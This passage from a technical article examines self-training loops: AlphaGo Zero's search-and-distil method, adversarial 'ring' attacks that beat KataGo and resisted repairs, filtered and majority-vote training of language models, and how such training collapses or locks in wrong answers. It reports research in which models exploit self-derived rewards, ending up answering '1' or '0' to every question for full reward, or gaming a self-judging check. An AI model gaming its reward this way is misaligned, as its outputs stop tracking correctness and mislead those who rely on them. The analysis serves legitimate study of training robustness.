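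1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
2. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes the move target, π.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. This gives the value target z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
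4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. The new network takes over the self-play only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term is a small penalty on the size of the parameters.

The first full run took three days and 4.9 million games, and the resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

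In a longer run of 40 days, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone, without search, reached 3,055. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo (3,144), which had needed a search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. Distillation had therefore transferred a great deal of the search's strength to the network, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points.

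In Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments, the guided search was only about 600 Elo points stronger than the network. This estimate comes from the guided search's 97% win rate against a plain search roughly as strong as the network. The next network can gain at most this much by imitating the guided search.

The form of the target matters too. In Hex, a network trained on the search's visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the chosen move, enough to win about 57% of games between them, even though the two predicted the search's choice about equally well. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can concentrate on decisions where the choice of move matters more.

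### Why the loop usually climbs

At each point in a simulation, the search picks the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for a, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried a, and N is the total for all moves. The constant c controls exploration and is separate from the one in the loss.

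Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, with c = 1 and 1,600 simulations. For simplicity, suppose also that each move's average value stays fixed. If the two values are equal, the visits split about 80 to 20, so the target matches the network's current probabilities and training changes nothing. If B's value is 0.1 higher, B gets about 1,300 visits, and its target probability rises to 81%.

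But if B is really the better move and the network values it 0.1 lower, B gets only about 65 visits. Its target falls to 4%, and in the next generation to less than 1%. The search increases the probability of moves with higher value estimates, so it improves the policy only when those estimates are good enough.

The estimates don't have to be perfect. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, the move with the highest estimate is at most 0.10 worse than the best move. Averaging also reduces independent errors. If the errors in single evaluations are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 1,600 evaluations has an error of about 0.005. But averaging does not reduce an error that the network repeats throughout the search tree.

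The results of finished games keep correcting the value estimates. Unlike a temporal-difference target, the result z contains no estimate by the network, so this part of the loop has no bootstrapping. The data also comes from recent versions of the program, so training is only weakly off-policy. Two ingredients of the deadly triad are therefore absent or weak. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress without oscillation or forgetting.

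AlphaGo Zero has two further safeguards. It mixes 25% random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search can try moves the network rates as unlikely. The 55% rule keeps most failed updates out of self-play, since a new network equal in strength to the old one would pass by luck about 2% of the time.

Anthony and colleagues found no need for such a test in Hex. Their networks improved at every iteration, with little variation across five runs, and learned faster than networks trained with REINFORCE. The final program won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59% when MoHex ran 100,000.

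### Which targets come from outside

| Part of AlphaGo Zero's training | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The positions | The program's own games |
| The move target π | The program's own search, which combines the network's estimates with the true rules |
| The value target z in a finished game | The rules of Go |
| The value target z in a resigned game | The program's own estimate that it has lost |
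| The decision to adopt a new network | Results of games against the previous best network |

Resignation saves time, but it means the program's own evaluation decides the result. To limit errors, AlphaGo Zero played 10% of games to the end even when it would have resigned, and used them to keep the share of resigned games that it could have won below 5%.

Iterated amplification has a similar structure but no external objective like z. Even in Go, where the rules give each game a correct outside score, both players are copies of the same program. The value network therefore learns only how often a position leads to a win against that program, in the kinds of position that program tends to reach.

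### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Anthony and colleagues argued that search stops a program from fitting its plans too closely to its current opponent, because it considers several replies to each move. Attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains much as AlphaGo Zero did, show that this protection is incomplete. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a second program, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo.

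The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

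Giving KataGo more search lowered the adversary's win rate only slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

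In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network learns a simple local rule for judging groups of stones, which works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on rings. According to a comment on *Beyond the Board*, rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well.

A rare mistake adds very little to the training loss. If rings mattered in one position out of 10,000, and the network predicted the wrong winner with full confidence every time, its average squared error would rise by only 0.0004. Self-play doesn't expose the mistake either, because the opponent misjudges rings in the same way and so doesn't play toward them.

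Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues show that real training can fall far short of this ideal, since KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

### Attempts to repair the blind spot

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. This applied the outside score to the missing positions, and the original adversary then won none of 50 games against a repaired network using just 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against repaired networks, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

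In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tested two other defenses. For one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, in case the usual network design caused the problem.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
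|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions | Modified ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more ring positions | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
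| KataGo, May 2024, with the latest attacks added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a continued attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

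The result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing.

The repairs made attacks harder, particularly when the program searched more. The nine rounds of defence usually produced a network that beat all the earlier attackers, and the new attacker hardly ever won at 4,096 visits. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended network. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to handle. The networks evidently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning to handle rings in general.

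The vision transformer result suggests that the usual network design is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing a single opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses does little to encourage exploration. They did not compare self-play with another training method, so the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, since attacking took 18 times as much as defending in their nine rounds.

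The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so it is unclear whether KataGo's 2026 networks still have the weakness. In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. He won the deciding game by playing safely for territory, so the match provides little evidence about how KataGo handles rings.

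### Language models that keep only checked solutions

Expert iteration for language models often replaces the tree search with a filter. A well-known example from 2022 is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which uses questions with known answers:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The procedure keeps the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. Where the model fails, it sees the right answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
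4. The original model trains on the collected solutions, and the trained model starts the next round.

ReST-EM, a later method, samples many solutions to each question and leaves out the hints in step 3. It also restarts training from the original model each round, so damage to the parameters does not carry over directly.

If P is the model's chance of passing the check on a question, filtering changes the probability of each solution y from p(y) to

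p(y)/P if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

Expert iteration applies the REINFORCE operator of Ghosh and colleagues, with an outside checker's verdict as the reward. The model generates the solutions, but since the reward comes from the checker, a wrong answer isn't rewarded just for being common, as it can be when a model trains on its own majority vote.

The filter can only choose among solutions the model produces. With 32 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of finding at least one correct solution. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is 3%. Easy problems also dominate the data unless the developer limits the number of solutions per problem. A problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 correct solutions, while one it solves 5% of the time contributes one or two.

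A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 70% right, and one in seven of the solutions that pass is a lucky guess. Training then also reinforces the reasoning in those lucky guesses. Program tests have a similar weakness if they miss errors.

Filtering also doesn't protect variety. On average it leaves the ratio between two correct solutions unchanged, so with finite samples their frequencies drift by chance, as in the counting learner. If one of them disappeared, the checker's results wouldn't show it, because every remaining solution would still be correct.

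Many current methods update the model after each small batch instead of collecting a dataset first. If a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, a plain REINFORCE update is a small training step on the correct solutions only. GRPO, a widely used alternative, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. In its basic form, GRPO therefore also makes failed attempts less likely.

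### A rise and collapse under a real grader

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with plain REINFORCE. A grader ran each program and returned pass or fail. In a 200-step run, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by the end. The problems and the grader stayed the same throughout.

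This was a single diagnostic run. The main experiments used several runs of ten consecutive rounds, usually with 20 steps per round. With early stopping, rounds ended sooner, based on when the previous round had peaked, and each new round started from the best version of the model in the previous one.

| Model and method | Runs | Average final pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, REINFORCE | 5 | 4.9% | 2.1–9.5% |
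| 7 billion, REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% |
| 7 billion, REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |
| 7 billion, GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% | 0–28.1% |

The pass rate also fell in these runs, but less sharply than in the diagnostic run. In an average round, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate peaked at 34% and ended at 17% with REINFORCE, and peaked at 37% and ended at 20% with GRPO. No round fell more than 50 points from its peak with either method.

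Part of that gap could be noise, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements is usually well above the last. If the true pass rate never changed and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap would be about 17 points. Lin also reports that 78% of the drop typically happened in one step, but noise could produce sudden drops like that too.

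The final scores are better evidence. On one held-out test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25% before training and an average of 12% after five rounds of REINFORCE. On a different held-out test, however, models averaged 42% after five rounds, higher than an untrained 32-billion-parameter model's 34%. The low scores after ten rounds make a real decline likely, but its size seems to depend heavily on the test and the length of training.

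Lin proposes that training first strengthens useful behaviour, then narrows the model around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards, reducing its variety and general programming knowledge. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't track the variety of the programs, so it remains an interpretation.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the decline. In three rounds of 50 steps, the final pass rates were 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty, compared with 6%, 75% and 22% without one. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each round to the damaged model from the round before. That doesn't explain the first round, which had no damaged predecessor.

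A correct grader can't guarantee steady progress because it scores programs one at a time, while each update changes parameters that affect all of them. If the training algorithm could compute exactly how a change affects the average reward, it could avoid lowering that reward by taking a small enough step. In practice, it estimates the effect from a limited sample and takes steps of a fixed size, so a step that makes one batch of correct programs more likely can make the model worse at other problems.

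Once the model has collapsed, the grader's scores provide little training signal. At a pass rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail on 85% of problems, and at 0.1% they all fail on 98%. When every reward is zero, the model learns nothing from those problems under either REINFORCE or GRPO. Lin continued training from steps 50, 100 and 150 of the diagnostic run. After 20 more steps, the pass rates were 81%, 77% and zero, respectively.

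The score is more useful if developers also use it to choose which version of the model to keep, as in AlphaGo Zero's 55% test. Early stopping partly does this, and the average final pass rate under REINFORCE was almost twice as high with it. But it didn't check the last update of the final round. One GRPO run with early stopping had a pass rate of about a third at the end of rounds 8 and 9, peaked at 35% in round 10 and finished at zero. Going back to the best version from that round would have avoided the zero, though a developer would need to test that version on fresh problems to check that its score wasn't just luck.

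## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Expert iteration trains on answers that an outside checker accepts. Majority-vote training replaces the checker with a vote among the model's own answers, so developers can use it on questions that nobody has answered yet. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this procedure:

1. Take a batch of 16 questions and sample 32 solutions to each.
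2. Find the most common final answer to each question, ignoring solutions that never reach one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model once by reinforcement learning, then repeat with new questions and the updated model.

The winner only has to be the most common answer. As *TRUER* (2026) notes, it may come from fewer than half of the samples.

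The method often works. In *CoRE* (2026), it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark pairs.

### A vote among three samples

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. In each generation, the model learns to match the result of a three-sample vote. The right answer wins if all three samples are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The new probability is therefore

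p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| Starting at 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, but 0.5 is unstable. Small deviations from it grow by half each generation. The counting learner's answers drifted by chance, with no change on average, whereas a vote consistently favours whichever answer is ahead.

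A larger vote speeds this up. With 15 samples, p rises from 0.60 to 0.787 in one generation. The dividing line stays at 0.5, however. As *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the more popular of two answers is right only when p exceeds 0.5. With more than two answers, the right one can win with a much smaller share of the votes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers.

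If a model starts with a 0.60 chance of answering correctly on each of 70 questions and a 0.40 chance on each of another 30, training raises its accuracy from 54% to 70%. The original model would also have scored about 70% by voting over a very large number of samples for each question. The trained model needs only one sample to reach that accuracy, but it almost never answers the 30 harder questions correctly.

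### The sharpening theorem

Sharpening means concentrating probability on outputs the model already preferred. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that majority-vote training does this under certain assumptions. They start from a standard objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. If p is the current probability of the winning answer, and the current policy serves as the reference, the best policy under this objective gives that answer probability

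p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). The theorem then makes two assumptions:

- The same answer wins the vote in every round.
- Every update moves p at least some fixed fraction of the way to p*.

Under these assumptions, p converges to 1, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. That factor is e^(−1/β) only if every update reaches p* exactly, and real updates fall far short of that. Solutions that lead to the winning answer keep their relative probabilities. The theorem holds whether or not the winning answer is correct.

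He et al. state the second assumption more weakly, saying only that p rises every round. The weaker version wouldn't be enough, since p could keep rising and still level off at 0.7, but their proof uses the stronger one.

They checked the theorem on four maths questions with 1,024 samples per vote. On each question, the winning answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. With the 8 samples they used in ordinary training, the winner is more likely to change early on.

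The result also depends on moving the reference along with the model. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that with a fixed reference, repeating the exact optimisation changes nothing after the first update. Suppose β = 1 and the winning answer starts at 60%. With a moving reference it rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, while with a fixed reference it stays at 80%. But a fixed reference only limits the increase this way when β is large. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, for which the formula multiplies the odds by e^1000, so the winning answer could become nearly certain even with a fixed reference.

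### Five rewards that rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition maths problems, using five rewards derived from the model's own outputs.

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Confident predictions, compared with a uniform guess | Gradual decline |
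| Probability | Solutions with a high total probability | Very short answers, since every extra token lowers the total |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

Performance rose and then fell under every reward. Early on, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, agreement among the samples kept rising while accuracy fell.

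They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Training eventually failed under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. How long training lasted depended heavily on the model. Under deliberately aggressive settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from training on correct answers.

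The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Its rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout its run. It might have collapsed later, but the evidence that every model will collapse is weaker than the evidence that all five rewards can fail.

### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with majority voting. Accuracy on other maths tests roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level the model reached when trained on correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the model trained with majority voting answered every question with a few incoherent words and a final answer of 1.

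This is an optimal policy for the reward, which doesn't require the answer to depend on the question.

The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this outcome, because it treats each question separately and has the model converge on the most likely answer to each. One answer can take over because the model uses the same parameters for every question. An update that makes "1" more likely on one question can make it slightly more likely on others. On hard questions, where no answer is common, that may be enough for "1" to win more votes and spread further. Shafayat and colleagues didn't trace this process directly, but it would help explain why their model collapsed sooner on harder problems.

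The words before the answer were close to random, so a developer who measured only the variety of the text would have missed the collapse. But the reward and the model's KL divergence from its original version both jumped as accuracy fell, and a developer could have detected both jumps without knowing the correct answers.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Majority voting helped at first, but performance collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model answered 0 to every question and received the full reward.

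They print two examples. In one, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The model could still solve these problems, but training had taught it to give a different final answer.

In their experiments, majority voting gave lasting improvements only in models with specialised maths training. They got it to work for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by first training the model on 52 billion tokens of maths text and then on worked solutions that included the full reasoning. Training on the same maths text and then on solutions without the reasoning did not help.

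### When training stayed stable

He et al. tested how dataset size affects collapse. They trained the same model on datasets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, each time for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its original version reached only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

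Shafayat and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a model trained on few questions soon gives the same answer to each one every time, and unanimous votes leave it unchanged. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree.

Training can remain stable while reinforcing wrong answers. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. After 100 training steps, every vote was wrong, but the model had improved on two other maths tests.

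Shafayat and colleagues found three other ways to prevent collapse or avoid its effects:

- **Easier questions:** Training on the easiest third of DAPO stayed stable for three passes and came close to training on the full dataset with correct answers. Choosing the questions with the most agreement worked too, and required no correct answers.
- **Labels from the original model:** Votes taken once, before training, gave similar performance without the collapse. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only where 1 won the original vote.
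- **Early stopping:** Correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.

He and colleagues argue that external checks could support longer training, because a checker doesn't get worse as the model changes. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then judged it in response to a second prompt. The accuracy of these judgments fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered to above 50%. The share of correct solutions kept rising.

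This is weak evidence for their wider claim. Although the arithmetic was easy to verify, the model did the checking itself, so the verdict was not strictly an outside signal. The result also depended on the wording of the checking prompt, since the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. A real grader would give a more reliable reward, though even that did not prevent collapse in Lin's programming experiments.

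### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Zuo and colleagues' model became more accurate than its initial majority vote, which would be impossible if training on the votes for one question affected only the answers to that question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen by looking at whole batches instead of single questions.

Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises its reward fastest. The update adds these gradients together. With 64 or more questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and errors matter mainly through their combined effect across the batch.

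Wilson and colleagues compare the two updates that the votes and the correct answers would produce from the same samples:

G(vote) = (1 − s) G(correct) + E.

E is at right angles to the correct update. The number s is the shrinkage, the share of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. The misdirection, m, is the length of E divided by the length of G(correct). Shrinkage acts much like a smaller learning rate, while misdirection turns the update away from the correct direction. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

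(1 − s) / √[(1 − s)² + m²],

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on Qwen3-4B-Base, s was 0.02 and m was 0.24. The votes delivered 98% of the correct update, and the direction was off by 14 degrees.

Misdirection depends on whether the errors are coherent, meaning that they push the parameters the same way on many questions. Suppose 100 wrong votes each add a sideways push of length 1. The combined push has a length of about 10 if the directions are unrelated, and 100 if they are all the same. The correct gradients share a direction, so their sum grows faster with batch size than the sum of incoherent errors.

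For large batches, the misdirection approaches

m = w L √(ρ(error) / ρ(correct)).

Here w is the share of questions with a wrong vote, L is the typical length of an error relative to a correct gradient, and each ρ is the average cosine between pairs of questions. If ρ(error) is zero, the misdirection vanishes no matter how many votes are wrong. If the errors are as long and as closely aligned as the correct gradients, 30% wrong votes leave a misdirection of 0.3 that increasing the batch size cannot remove.

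In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between correct gradients was 0.022 on questions where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The average cosine between errors was below 0.0005, about the same as for random rewards. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the estimated cosine between the average vote update and the average correct update was 1 within the margin of error.

The model also improved on questions outside the training data. The original model's majority vote was wrong on 66 hard test questions. After 20 training steps, the majority vote was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling without training would correct. Only 3 of the 68 votes that had been right became wrong.

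### Random errors and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues tested the role of coherence by flipping some of the right-or-wrong marks on the same set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they chose the marks at random. In the other they flipped the marks on the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors favoured shorter responses on every question. The table gives the estimated cosine between each version's update and the correct update.

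| Share of marks flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The cosine estimates for random flips can exceed 1 through sampling error, and the one at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. Theory also predicts a cosine of 1. With 30% random flips, a correct response has an expected reward of 0.7 and an incorrect one 0.3. Correct responses still earn more, so the expected update keeps its direction, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, which cuts the update to 40% of its original length. Flipping the same share of rewards by the shared rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction.

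Majority voting gave the wrong mark to only 7.5% of these responses, and its cosine was 0.997. The share is low partly because a wrong vote still gives many responses the right mark, as *CoRE* points out. If a wrong answer wins with 30% of the samples, the right answer has 20% and other wrong answers have 50%, then the responses in that last 50% are still rightly marked wrong.

This can make the rewards look more accurate overall than they are. In one training run that *TRUER* audited, 82% of the reward errors in the last part of the run were rewards for wrong answers.

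Other self-derived rewards showed more coherent errors. Self-certainty, which rewards confident responses on every question, had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after adjusting for length. On two Llama models, the adjusted cosine was below 0.8.

Rahman and colleagues tested errors that resemble wrong votes more closely than random flips do. On some questions, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing the answers to up to 30% of questions made little difference in most settings. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved with 70% replaced, but Llama models got worse with 50% replaced, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles. Tolerance for wrong votes therefore depends on the model and the subject as well as on how the errors combine.

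### How far the cancellation goes

Wilson and colleagues limit their claim to individual updates. Small differences can still build up over a run. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on a standard maths test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers had raised it to 84.5%. Over the nine steps the researchers examined, the errors also added up slightly faster than if they had been unrelated from one step to the next.

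They trained only one model, with two runs per reward, and their main runs lasted 26 steps. The majority-vote run's entropy rose sharply after step 15, but they didn't analyse that stage. Qwen models can also improve from rewards unrelated to correctness, so this model may improve more readily than others under a flawed reward. Their gradient comparisons leave out the rescaling done by Adam, the optimizer, which could change the direction of the updates.

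These limits make the result easier to reconcile with the collapses. Twenty steps of 256 questions cover 5,120 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600, so Wilson and colleagues may have stopped measuring before a decline began. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 questions per batch, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the direction shared by correct gradients starts to dominate only at about 37 to 66. Once the same wrong answer wins on many questions, the errors could point the same way, and a larger batch would no longer cancel them.

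Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model has widely shared misconceptions, or when it sees the same questions until errors accumulate. The second prediction may be compatible with the stability that He and colleagues found on small datasets, where 128 problems came up about 150 times each. Those runs avoided a general collapse, but they could still have made wrong answers to the training questions permanent.

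The two groups that tested labels from the original model also disagree about their value. Wilson and colleagues found that by step 20, these labels were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that they worked about as well as current votes and were more stable. Both results can be true because most of the shortfall was shrinkage, which slows learning without changing its direction. Misdirection rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

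## How early errors become permanent

Wrong votes can cancel out within a single update, but over hundreds of updates a model can still settle permanently on a wrong answer to a particular question.

### What lock-in means

A wrong answer is locked in when it is so probable that the model rarely produces anything else, and further training by the same method doesn't, on average, make it less probable. *The Race Is Decided Early!* sets the threshold at a probability of 95%, in experiments where a model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter. Suppose one other answer has the remaining 5% and each vote has eight samples. All eight samples agree 66% of the time, and the model then doesn't change. The less probable answer wins only about one vote in 5,000. In nearly all the other votes, it is in the minority, and training makes it even less probable.

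Slow learning can look like lock-in for a while because the wrong answer persists in both cases, but the average update differs. If the rival is correct and an outside checker replaces the vote, about 34% of groups of eight contain the correct answer, and training on each of those groups makes it more common. The model that was locked in when trained on the vote therefore learns slowly when trained with the checker.

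Lock-in can also happen without collapse. For example, a model can keep giving wrong answers to a tenth of its questions while it answers the rest correctly and in varied words. A score from outside the model does not always prevent lock-in. The rules of Go decide who wins, yet Go programs kept misjudging rings of stones that rarely appeared in their games against themselves.

### How early chance decides a lasting outcome

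A reinforced urn shows the mechanism without a neural network. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws matter most, because one extra ball changes the share far more when the urn holds three balls than when it holds a thousand.

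The reinforcement is stronger if the odds of adding red are the square of the ratio of red to blue. With two red balls and one blue, the next ball is then red with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3. Like a majority vote, this rule gives the leading colour more than its proportional share. Eventually, every new ball is the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first colour added takes over in about 88% of runs.

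The size of each step matters too. If red starts with 11 balls and blue with 10, blue still takes over about 35% of the time. With 110 against 100 it does so about 12% of the time, and with 1,100 against 1,000 about 0.01%. Red leads by 10% in all three cases, but each new ball changes the proportions less in a fuller urn. Chance can therefore overturn the initial lead when steps are large but rarely does when they are small, regardless of which colour is correct.

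### The race between two answers

Majority-vote training behaves much like the second urn. *The Race Is Decided Early!* gives the probability that the second most common answer overtakes the first:

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ( g / (σ√η) ).

Here g is the initial gap, the logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's. Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The effective step η is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly an update moves the gap. The constant σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes:

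σ² = ∫ v(t) e^(−2I(t)) dt,

where t is the number of updates multiplied by η, v(t) is the variance of the vote's effect on the gap, and e^(I(t)) is how much training has magnified an initial gap by time t. Early votes count most because later training magnifies their effects. The formula is exact only in the limit of small steps, for two answers that start nearly level and ahead of the rest.

Suppose three answers start at 42%, 38% and 20%, with eight samples per vote. The gap is 0.10 and σ is about 0.46. The runner-up, at 38%, wins about 25% of the time with η = 0.1 and about 1.5% of the time with η = 0.01. If the runner-up is the correct answer, training more cautiously with the smaller η makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

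Larger votes have a similar effect. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the answer that would win among unlimited samples from the one that wins a particular vote. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one 45% of the time, the correct answer wins about 38% of nine-sample votes but only 16% of 101-sample votes. Taking more samples makes the model's leading answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong. In the race experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B's leading answer was wrong and its second was right on 113 questions. The right answer won 19% of runs on these questions with four samples per vote and 12% with 32.

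### How shared parameters shift the boundary

The formula assumes that training can change each answer's score separately. In a network, the scores share parameters, so pushing down the unpopular answers also moves the two leaders. The leader more closely tied to those answers loses more. An even race then no longer starts from a tie, and the formula becomes

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ( (g + B) / (σ√η) ),

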